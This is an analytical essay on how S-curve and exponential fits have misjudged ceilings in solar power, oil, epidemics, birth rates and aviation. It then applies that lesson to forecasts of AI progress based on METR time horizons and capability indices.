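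An exponential fitted to the same scores would have been only three years off. That may be luck, because on the logarithmic scale, which Modis used in 2002, the exponential was 19 years too early and the logistic curve 21 years too late. The test is also not fully independent, since Modis already regarded AI as a milestone when he drew up the list. But it shows that his estimate of the peak changed even when the list stayed the same.

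With AI included, the exponential fitted to the scores puts the next milestone around 2040, and Modis's logistic curve puts it around 2050. Those dates are far enough apart for the timing of the next milestone to favour one curve over the other, provided that someone defines beforehand what would count as a milestone.

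## Ceilings forecast too early and too late

All five ceilings that Modis published in 2012 were too low, and forecasters outside his school have made the same mistake with solar power, oil, Covid-19 and birth rates. Governments and companies have long made the opposite mistake, and were still planning for fast growth when aircraft speeds and nuclear capacity levelled off.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways* (Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong, 2017) compares the IEA's solar projections since 2002 with actual installations. Yearly installations were rising steeply, but in each edition the IEA started from the new, higher level and projected that they would stay roughly flat for decades.

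In *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012), the IEA expected the world's solar capacity to grow from 67 gigawatts (GW) in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035. The world installed more than that 2035 total in 2025 alone, adding 664 GW according to SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026), or 698 GW according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* by de l'Epine, Dominguèz and colleagues (2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) was just as cautious in its *International Energy Outlook 2016* (2016). The table compares some of these projections with later figures, including national totals from IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026). The first and last rows rely on two pv magazine articles, *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

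| Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| IEA, 2010: 180 GW worldwide in 2024 | passed in January 2015 |
| IEA, 2012: just over 600 GW worldwide in 2035 | nearly 3,000 GW in 2025 |
| EIA, 2016: 61 GW in the United States in 2040 | 268 GW in 2025 |
| EIA, 2016: 98 GW in OECD Europe in 2040 | 406 GW in the European Union in 2025 |
| IEA, 2018: yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | at least 664 GW added in 2025 |

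The IEA called these solar projections scenarios, and they weren't S-curve fits. The central scenario assumed that governments would keep to their existing and announced policies. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found this a poor excuse in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. He asked why, if policy had produced the growth, the same policies would stop producing it.

Koomey also pointed out that the cost of solar panels had fallen by 20 to 25 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, which anyone could have checked at the time. If the world had kept installing 100 GW a year for twenty years from the end of 2018, when it had about 500 GW, total capacity would have grown fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Panels would then have become 40 to 49 percent cheaper even with no rise in annual installations. Hoekstra and colleagues also note that manufacturers could already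 make more than 75 GW of panels a year in 2016, while an IEA projection to 2050 required less than 50 GW a year.

Some of the error was harder to avoid. The IEA raised its forecast of renewable growth by 76 percent between 2020 and 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*. The IEA attributed the last revision in that period to the energy crisis and the policies that followed it.

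Extending the exponential, by contrast, would have overestimated solar's growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) reports that solar energy use grew by 42.5 percent a year from 1983 to 2013, and that at this rate solar would supply 20 percent of the world's energy in 2027. The same rate implies a share of about 10 percent in 2025, but the actual share was between 3 and 4 percent.

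At 42.5 percent a year, the 67 GW of capacity in 2011 would have grown to about 9,500 GW by the end of 2025. A straight line between the IEA's figures for 2011 and 2035 gives about 380 GW for the same date. Compared with actual capacity, the exponential was too high by a factor of three and the IEA figure was too low by a factor of nearly eight.

Growth in yearly solar installations slowed from 85 percent in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). SolarPower Europe forecasts an 8 percent fall in 2026, the first in over twenty years, which it attributes mainly to policy changes in China but also to congested grids and a lack of storage. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) noted that experts had long expected grid and storage problems to slow solar down. These problems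 are a real limit, but the experts expected them to take effect far too early.

The IEA again projects annual solar additions below the current level, at about 540 GW by 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. SolarPower Europe expects additions to recover to 864 GW a year by 2030. One bad year in China is not enough to show which forecast is right.

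### Oil, Covid-19 and birth rates

In 1956 the Shell geophysicist M. King Hubbert forecast that American oil production would peak around 1970, which it did. But by 2000, the United States was producing 2.3 times as much oil as his symmetrical curve predicted, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*. He had also expected world production to peak by 2000 at the latest. Later analysts forecast a peak in the few years after 2000, and one of them, Kenneth Deffeyes, predicted it for 24 November 2005. The world produced about 85 million barrels of oil and other liquid fuels a day that year, and more than 100 million in 2025. GEO ExPro's *Hubbert's Peak* describes the world peak as not yet reached.

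Even writers who sympathise with the peak-oil movement accept that it was too pessimistic about supply. Resilience's *Peak oil 20 years later* (2018) acknowledges this about the 1998 article by Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère that revived the subject, but still describes the article as a valuable warning.

Oil should have been a favourable case for forecasting a ceiling because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, forecasters had plenty of data and the amount of oil in the ground is finite. But the amount worth extracting depends on prices and drilling methods. EPRINC's *History of Oil Production Forecasts* (2025) describes evidence of this from estimates made with Hubbert's method for two American oil regions, the San Joaquin Valley and the Permian Basin. Analysts raised the 1964 estimates substantially in 1982, and actual production in 2000 was higher still.

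The Covid-19 forecasts failed faster. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that used a logistic model and machine learning to predict that infections worldwide would peak in late October and eventually total 14.12 million. Confirmed cases passed that total that July and were at least ten times as high by September 2021.

The forecast ceiling of 14 million cases was less than 0.2 percent of the world's population, far too few people for immunity to slow the epidemic. Cases could have levelled off there only if restrictions had worked almost everywhere and stayed in place. Logistic curves fitted the early Chinese outbreaks well, but researchers fitted them after strict controls had ended those outbreaks.

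With birth rates, the disputed limit is a floor instead of a ceiling. The essayist Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) that the United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten in countries where they then kept falling. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023 before rising slightly. Demographers could have known from Europe that birth rates don't stop falling at the replacement level of 2.1, but they had no comparable evidence of where the floor was. Alexander's chart covers only countries with declining birth rates, so it doesn't measure the overall accuracy of the UN's fertility projections.

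### Airspeed and nuclear power

The official airspeed record rose from 975 km/h in 1945 to about 3,330 km/h in 1965. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached orbital speed by about 2000. Instead, it reached 3,530 km/h in 1976 and hasn't been broken since. Rocket planes have flown about twice as fast, but they don't count toward this record.

Engineers in the 1960s had good reason to expect gains in airspeed to slow. At three times the speed of sound, friction with the air makes an aircraft too hot for ordinary aluminium, and jet engines were near their limits. Passenger aircraft reached an economic limit sooner. The US government expected airlines to buy around 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but only 14 Concordes entered airline service. They burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and many countries banned supersonic flight over land because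 of the noise. Alexander cites airspeed as a ceiling that a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted together.

Forecasts of nuclear capacity were even further off. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have roughly 4,000 GW by 2000, but it had about 350 GW. The forecasters assumed that electricity demand would keep growing rapidly and that nuclear plants would make up a growing share of new power stations. Demand growth slowed sharply after the oil price rise of 1973, and American utilities began cancelling reactors soon afterwards.

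Reactors take years to build, so the order books of the late 1970s already showed that nuclear capacity would fall far short of higher forecasts. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's more cautious forecast came much closer.

### Which error is more common

People usually choose such cases to make a point. Alexander gives three examples of failed forecasts, for birth rates, solar power and AI progress (an S-curve fitted by a Wharton team), and all three put the levelling-off too early. Someone arguing that forecasts put it too late could cite supersonic airliners and nuclear power. Neither set of examples shows how often each error occurs.

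Studies that cover every forecast from one source are more informative. Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed all the IEA outlooks published from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. The IEA had been largely right about total energy demand but had greatly underestimated solar and other variable renewables. Using similar methods, the agency had made large errors mainly where growth was fast. The LUT researchers' own forecast may be too high. They think solar installations will reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and may reach 3,000 GW a year in the 2030s, well above the industry's central forecast.

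*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) similarly compares its forecasts with scenarios from models that combine the economy and the climate. For solar, 85 percent of the scenarios had higher costs than the paper's median forecast. For wind, the two agreed fairly well. Some scenarios had less renewable capacity in 2040 than the world has today, because they were out of date.

*How predictable is technological progress?* tested simple extrapolations of cost on historical data for a wider range of technologies, 53 in all. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, about as fast as a random walk around a steady trend would predict. The paper's exploratory work on production suggested that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential trend.

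This suggests that the risk of error depends on both the quantity being forecast and the forecasting method. Extending an exponential is a reasonable default for costs, but it eventually tends to overestimate production. Fitting a logistic curve to early data usually puts the ceiling too low, for the statistical reasons given earlier. Wagenvoort's 120 completed S-curves can't show which error is more common, because that would require a sample of trends chosen before anyone knew how they ended.

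### Expecting a trend to last as long again

Alexander proposes that when nobody understands what causes a trend, we should expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He calls this Lindy's law. Taking 2019 as the start of the current AI trend, he calculates a 22 percent chance that it will end within two years.

The rule assumes that people come across a trend at a random point in its life. Suppose it has lasted t years so far and will last T years in total. Then t/T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend will continue for more than s further years if t/T is less than t/(t + s), and the probability of this is

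P(more than s further years) = t/(t + s)

This probability is one half when s = t, so the median remaining life equals the trend's age. Counting from 2019 to 2026, the trend is seven years old, so the chance that it lasts more than two further years is 7/9, and the chance that it ends sooner is 2/9, or 22 percent. The median is seven more years, which Alexander describes as the average expectation, but the mean of the distribution is infinite.

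The start date makes a large difference. Alexander says most people choose 2019, somewhat arbitrarily, and mentions 2017 as an alternative. Others could choose 2012, the year of AlexNet, or 2024, when OpenAI released the first widely used "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering.

| Start of the trend | Years so far | Chance of ending within two years | Median end date |
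|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2017 | 9 | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019 | 7 | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 | 50% | 2028 |

Forecasts for solar power have the same problem. An observer in 2012 who used installation records going back to 2000 would have expected yearly installations to grow until 2024, which is very close to what happened. The longer series on solar energy use, which starts in 1983, would have given 2041.

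Alexander's rule concerns when a trend "changes shape", which includes speeding up. The 22 percent therefore covers the chance that AI progress will speed up within two years as well as the chance that it will level off. He accepts that AI progress might accelerate if AI starts to improve itself, which would also end the current trend.

Sandberg and colleagues discuss astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's earlier version of the rule. They say it can apply to the date of an S-curve's inflection point if the start of the process is known, but they urge caution and cite published criticism. A logistic curve has no starting date because it extends back indefinitely at ever lower levels, so anyone using the rule has to choose one.

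They consider the rule a poor fit for the level of an S-curve, and applying it to the level can contradict applying it to time. If a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, applying the rule to time gives an even chance of at least seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase. Applying it to the level gives a median ceiling of only twice today's value. A forecaster who knows nothing about the process has no basis for choosing between them.

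The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask how long a trend will last when it has become spectacular or has started to falter. They also usually know something about the process. Under the rule, a 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24, which anyone who knows about dogs would reject. Airspeed had been rising since 1903, and in 1965 the rule would have given only a 15 percent chance that the last record would be set within 11 years. An engineer who knew about heating and jet engines could have given a better estimate.

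Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better and offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance. He mainly demands that people who predict an imminent ceiling either explain their model or accept a default like this one. That's reasonable, but people who expect the trend to continue should meet the same standard. By his own rule, there is an even chance that the AI trend will change by 2033.

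### What each error costs

Solar manufacturers suffered badly from expecting too much growth, even in years when the IEA expected far too little. In 2011, factories could have made about 20 GW more solar cells than they did. Prices collapsed, and Q-Cells, Europe's largest cell maker, went bankrupt in April 2012, though households and installers benefited from cheaper panels. The companies that built those factories had correctly expected growth over the next decade but overestimated it for the next year. Chinese manufacturers were in a similar position by late 2025, with too many factories and heavy losses, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*.

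Nuclear power produced larger losses because each plant costs so much. In the 1970s a group of public utilities in Washington State began building five reactors because it expected electricity demand to keep growing fast. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion in bonds for two of the others.

Expecting change to slow sooner than it does costs money in other ways. Several European governments guaranteed solar producers a fixed price for ten to twenty years and didn't cut the price for new projects as quickly as costs fell. Investors rushed in at returns far higher than necessary, and in most cases consumers paid for it through their electricity bills.

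In an epidemic, a forecast that cases are about to level off can lead a government to lift restrictions or prepare too few hospital beds. Sandberg and colleagues think errors about the inflection date generally do more harm than errors about the ceiling, because the inflection often affects decisions that people have to make soon. They also note that a forecast can change the outcome. A gloomy prediction is useful if it persuades people to act and the epidemic ends early, even though the prediction turns out to be wrong.

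### A worked decision

Suppose a company must decide now how much capacity to have in ten years. Demand is 100 units today and growing at a proportional rate of 0.2 a year. The company considers one exponential and two logistic curves, all growing at that rate today. The weights are invented for the example.

| Scenario | Weight | Demand in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 200 | 30% | 196 |
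| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 40% | 506 |
| Exponential | 30% | 739 |

If the company builds 506 units, it has a 30 percent chance of being 233 units short and a 30 percent chance of having 310 units too many, so the expected shortage is 70 units and the expected surplus is 93. The next table multiplies each by its cost per unit and does the same for the other two choices.

| Cost per unit | Build 196 | Build 506 | Build 739 |
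|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage 1, surplus 4 | **287** | 442 | 1,024 |
| Shortage 1, surplus 1 | 287 | **163** | 256 |
| Shortage 4, surplus 1 | 1,148 | 373 | **256** |

The lowest cost in each row is in bold. The best choice moves from the smallest plant to the largest, even though the company's beliefs about future demand don't change. Two people can therefore agree on the chance of an early ceiling and still disagree about what to do, because one would pay for idle factories and the other for blackouts.

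The weights still matter near the thresholds. The company should build only 196 units if the weight on the low ceiling exceeds the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs. In the first row, this threshold is 20 percent and the weight is 30 percent, so the company should build 196. If better evidence lowered the weight to 15 percent, it should build 506, even though a surplus costs four times as much as a shortage.

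If the company can expand in less than seven years, it could start small and decide on the rest in year 3. Demand would by then be about 154 units with the low ceiling, 178 with the high ceiling and 182 on the exponential. Reasonably good data would be enough to identify the low ceiling, but hardly enough to separate the other two scenarios. Solar parks usually take a year or two to build, so their developers can wait for such data, but a utility that needs a nuclear plant in ten years has to order it now.

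## S-curves fitted to AI progress

New AI models come out so often that forecasters can test a curve fitted to AI progress within months. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the best-known record of AI progress and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed. By May, the newest model's result on that record was more than four times the curve's ceiling. The long-run exponential the researchers were questioning was also too low, by almost as much.

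### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, which they call the time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It says nothing about how long the model itself works. METR calculates it in three steps:

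1. It assembles tasks, mostly in software. The original suite had 170, from a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script to projects that take an expert up to 30 hours.
2. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where nobody has succeeded, researchers estimate the time.
3. It runs each AI model on the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

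p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80 percent success were about one-fifth as long as those at 50 percent, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete about 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks.

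This formula is an S-curve, but it describes how success depends on task length at one moment. To track change over time, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line, which means that h grows exponentially. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Growth from 2024 to 2025 looked faster, and on that trend the date could be as early as 2027.

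In an appendix, they considered other curves. Straight lines and hyperbolas fitted the horizons poorly, whereas the exponential had an R² of at least 0.96 with only two parameters. With 11 frontier models to fit, they thought a curve with more parameters would probably overfit. They wrote of the logistic curve that, without evidence that the horizon is levelling off, "it is essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Because of this identifiability problem, the exponential's close fit is not evidence against a later plateau.

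### A ceiling of three and a half hours

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) thought METR had dismissed a plateau too quickly. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as the frontier, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025. Alexander lists this fit among forecasts that put the levelling-off too early.

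With the inflection date fixed, a new least-squares fit to METR's horizons gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes. The fit's mean squared error is 28, close to the 27.4 that Ge and colleagues report, so the curve should be nearly the same as theirs. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, was already at 79 percent of this ceiling.

The early ceiling depends on how errors are measured. The logistic fit minimised the squared error in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of minutes. The next table compares the recalculated logistic with an exponential fitted to the same 15 models using METR's method.

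| Model | METR's horizon | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 54 minutes | 64 minutes | 51 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 127 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 minutes | 161 minutes | 129 minutes |

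For GPT-2 the logistic is too low by a factor of about 10,000, but that is a gap of only two seconds, which adds almost nothing to the squared error. A 10 percent error is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about half a minute for GPT-4, so after squaring, the newer model's error counts 900 times as much. The logistic can therefore follow the few models from 2025, which happened to rise in a nearly straight line. As with Modis's milestones, a fit to logarithms gives every point equal weight, so the exponential stays close to the oldest models but is less accurate on the newest.

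Either scale can be justified. Someone who wants to predict how many minutes the next model will gain may not care how well a curve fitted in minutes matches GPT-2. But the result here depends on the choice. When the logistic is fitted to the logarithms of the same 15 horizons, the best fit has no ceiling, because the newest models lie above the long-run exponential.

The choice of scale also explains most of the logistic's apparent advantage. Ge and colleagues give METR's exponential a mean squared error of 340, against 27 for their curve. But METR didn't choose its line to minimise errors in minutes. An exponential fitted to do so has an error of just under 90, which removes about four fifths of the gap. The logistic still does better, though it has one more parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

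### Base ability multiplied by reasoning

Their other proposal gives a reason to expect a plateau. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models. Ge and colleagues suggest that the underlying language models were by then running out of easy gains, and that reasoning kept overall growth going. They write the horizon as

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

where b is base ability, r is reasoning ability, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both abilities follow logistic curves over time, and r is zero for a model that doesn't reason. The fit puts the inflection of base ability on 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026, four months after the paper appeared.

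They also prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and levels off after the last inflection. The product's proportional growth rate is the sum of its factors' rates, and each of those falls throughout. Unlike the sums of S-curves described earlier, such a product can therefore never speed up in proportional terms. But the equation they fitted isn't quite such a product, because of the 1 in the bracket. While r is tiny the bracket barely grows, and once r rises sharply the bracket's growth rate jumps. The proof therefore doesn't cover the fitted equation, which can reproduce faster growth after 2024.

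Versions of the equation with logistic abilities had a mean squared error of 204 minutes squared, against 2,875 with exponential ones. This is weak evidence for the logistic within this framework, because Ge and colleagues fitted the equations to pass-and-fail results but measured their error in minutes. A more flexible spline had an error of 512, even though it should be able to follow the data at least as closely as the logistic.

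Ge and colleagues forecast a plateau because their model has only two factors. They say another breakthrough as large as reasoning would add a third, and growth could then continue. They leave the likelihood of such a breakthrough to experts in the field.

They also call continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to make a rigorous one themselves. The version accepted by ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the disclaimer.

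### What newer models did to the forecasts

METR changed its task suite shortly before Ge and colleagues' paper came out. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) uses 228 tasks and puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, up from 137 on the earlier suite. This moved GPT-5, which Ge and colleagues had included, above their ceiling even though the model had not improved, so a fair test has to account for the change.

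One later model, Claude Opus 4.5, has a result on the original suite. Anthropic released it on 24 November 2025, five days after the last model in the fit. In December METR estimated its horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, about 40 percent above the ceiling. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. The next two results were much higher.

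The forecasts in the table are new calculations from the 15 horizons that Ge and colleagues used. The last forecast column uses only the ten newest horizons, from GPT-4o onward.

| Model | Logistic | Exponential, all 15 | Exponential, newest 10 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.7 hours | 2.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 4.8 hours (original suite) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 hours | 2.8 hours | 5.3 hours | about 12 hours (revised suite) |
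| Claude Mythos Preview (March 2026) | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 7.0 hours | at least 16 hours (revised suite) |

A ceiling of three and a half hours is no longer tenable, because Opus 4.6's horizon is three and a half times that long. The change of task suite is too small to explain the difference, since it raised GPT-5's horizon by 56 percent and Opus 4.5's by about 11 percent. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, but this lowered recent horizons by at most 20 percent, far too little to bring Opus 4.6 back under the ceiling.

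The long-run exponential and the logistic both underestimated Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about four, because growth had sped up. In January, METR calculated from the revised suite that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that the seven-month exponential was a poor guide to the near future, but horizons grew faster than it predicted instead of levelling off.

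Their two-factor equation is harder to judge. They report that its forecasts resemble METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, when the exponential stands at just under five hours. If the resemblance is close, the equation also put the time horizons of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview several times too low. Its distinctive prediction is that growth flattens after the middle of 2026, but METR has little data for that period. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's chart as ending with Mythos in May. In June, METR reported horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, but it doesn't regard them as robust.

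Refitting the logistic to the time horizons, in minutes, of six models measured on the revised suite, with Mythos Preview counted as exactly 16 hours, puts the inflection in early February 2026 and the ceiling at about 25 hours. The inflection is eight months later than in the earlier fit, and the ceiling is seven times higher. If the true figure for Mythos Preview is 24 hours, the best fit has no ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found the same drift in their simulated epidemic.

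In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Locating a model's horizon requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR has few that are long enough. The human completion times are also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers estimated the times for many of the longer tasks. Only 96 of the 162 tasks in the two longer groups have times measured from people who completed them.

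Some analysts leave out the highest values. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, fits its trend lines only to models with horizons of up to 16 hours, following METR's own rule. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the fit, but it also discards the models most likely to show whether growth is slowing or speeding up.

### Counting famous AI systems

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, also forecast a slowdown, using counts instead of tests. They took the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research:

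| Wave | Systems added by the end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957 |
| Second | 63 | 1993 |
| Third | 1,665 | mid-2024 |

According to one S-curve analysis, AI was developing fastest around 2024, and the current wave will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. The analysis classes large language models as an extension of the third wave, not the start of a fourth.

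The data end before the midpoint of the third wave, when that wave is at about 42 percent of its fitted ceiling. The forecast peak comes about a year after the last observation, and logistic fits made early in a wave tend to place the peak soon after the data end. The three-wave curve also has ten parameters, so it can easily fit the data better than a single exponential.

The three waves were harder to distinguish from the log-periodic power law, a formula from research on stock-market bubbles in which growth accelerates toward a critical date. The power law fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.9995 against 0.9996, and the two were practically tied on a measure that also allows for the number of parameters. The three waves had smaller percentage errors, averaging 3 percent against 15 percent. Still, the totals barely favour either the three waves, which level off, or the power law, which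 describes a singularity.

Jin and colleagues checked their result against running totals of AI papers from 2008 to 2023. For all papers together, the midpoint was again close to 2024. The curve for all papers projected 2.8-fold growth from the 2023 level, but separate fits to the eight subfields projected only 2.2-fold growth. The fit for language processing placed the peak in new papers in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, but the number of new papers has grown a great deal since then.

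Even a perfect forecast of these totals would not show how capable AI systems will be. A chess program adds as much to the count as a model that writes software. The count levels off when laboratories stop producing notable new systems, which could happen because progress has stopped or because a few companies are producing fewer but much better systems.

### How the scale shapes the curve

Many AI tests measure the percentage of questions a model gets right, which has to level off at 100 or below. The next table uses METR's formula, with a β of 0.86, to show how scores would change on a test made up entirely of one-hour tasks if the time horizon doubled every seven months.

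| Month | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 seconds | 0 | 3% |
| 14 | 3.75 minutes | 2 | 8% |
| 28 | 15 minutes | 4 | 23% |
| 42 | 1 hour | 6 | 50% |
| 56 | 4 hours | 8 | 77% |
| 70 | 16 hours | 10 | 92% |
| 84 | 64 hours | 12 | 97% |

The same progress makes the horizon grow exponentially, the number of doublings rise linearly, and the score follow a logistic curve. The score's curve has its inflection in month 42 because the tasks take an hour. With four-hour tasks, the inflection would come in month 56. Mixing easy and hard questions makes the curve rise more gradually, and faulty questions can lower its ceiling, but the score still cannot exceed 100 percent. A flattening score is therefore not evidence that ability is levelling off.

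Time horizons have no upper limit by definition, which is one reason METR uses them, but in practice the task suite limits how long a horizon METR can measure. If METR kept the same tasks while models improved, its estimates would become meaningless somewhere above 16 hours, and anyone who plotted them uncritically might see a plateau.

The research group Epoch AI gets round the limits of single tests by combining many of them into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item-response theory. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from who answered what correctly. In its simplest form,

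p = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is ability and d is difficulty. Because the method estimates difficulty too, harder tests can extend the scale upward when models have mastered the old ones.

This equation becomes METR's if difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of the time people need. Ability is then proportional to the logarithm of the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of points, and exponential growth in the horizon becomes a straight line on the index. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, Epoch's index rose by 24 points and METR's revised horizon doubled about six times, or roughly four points per doubling. By Epoch's figures, the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At four points per doubling, that is equivalent to the horizon doubling every three and a half months.

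Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this relationship on METR's own data, which covered 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the models' abilities without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes humans. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's time horizons on a logarithmic plot. Linear growth in an ability index is therefore consistent with exponential growth in time horizons.

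If the index rises in a straight line, a model's odds of completing a given task multiply by the same factor every year. Neither scale is more natural than the other, so one could call this steady progress in index points or exponential progress in odds.

Claims that change is at its peak also depend on the scale. A logistic curve in hours has no inflection on a logarithmic scale, where its slope is the proportional growth rate. Progress would appear to slow all along on the index, but to speed up until the midpoint when measured by the horizons. Modis's peak depends on his choice of scale in the same way.

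A ceiling in time horizons should appear in the index more reliably than an inflection would, because if horizons level off at some number of hours, their logarithms level off too. The index is therefore a useful check on the two-factor equation after July 2026, when METR's chart provides no further evidence. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts OpenAI's newest model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, a rise of about 16 points a year and slightly above the trend. This shows no flattening, but one model two months after the curves were predicted to diverge is weak evidence.

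Converting points back into hours is riskier. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the straight line either. If tasks of 20 hours and 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon from one to the other. If difficulty rose steeply beyond 20 hours, horizons would stall while ability kept growing.

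Kwa and colleagues note that a system able to do at least half of everything human experts can do, however long it takes the experts, would have an infinite 50 percent horizon. If anyone builds one, the horizon curve must outgrow every exponential and reach infinity at a finite date, as a hyperbola does. This singularity would come from the unit of measurement, and the system's ability could have risen at a steady rate throughout.
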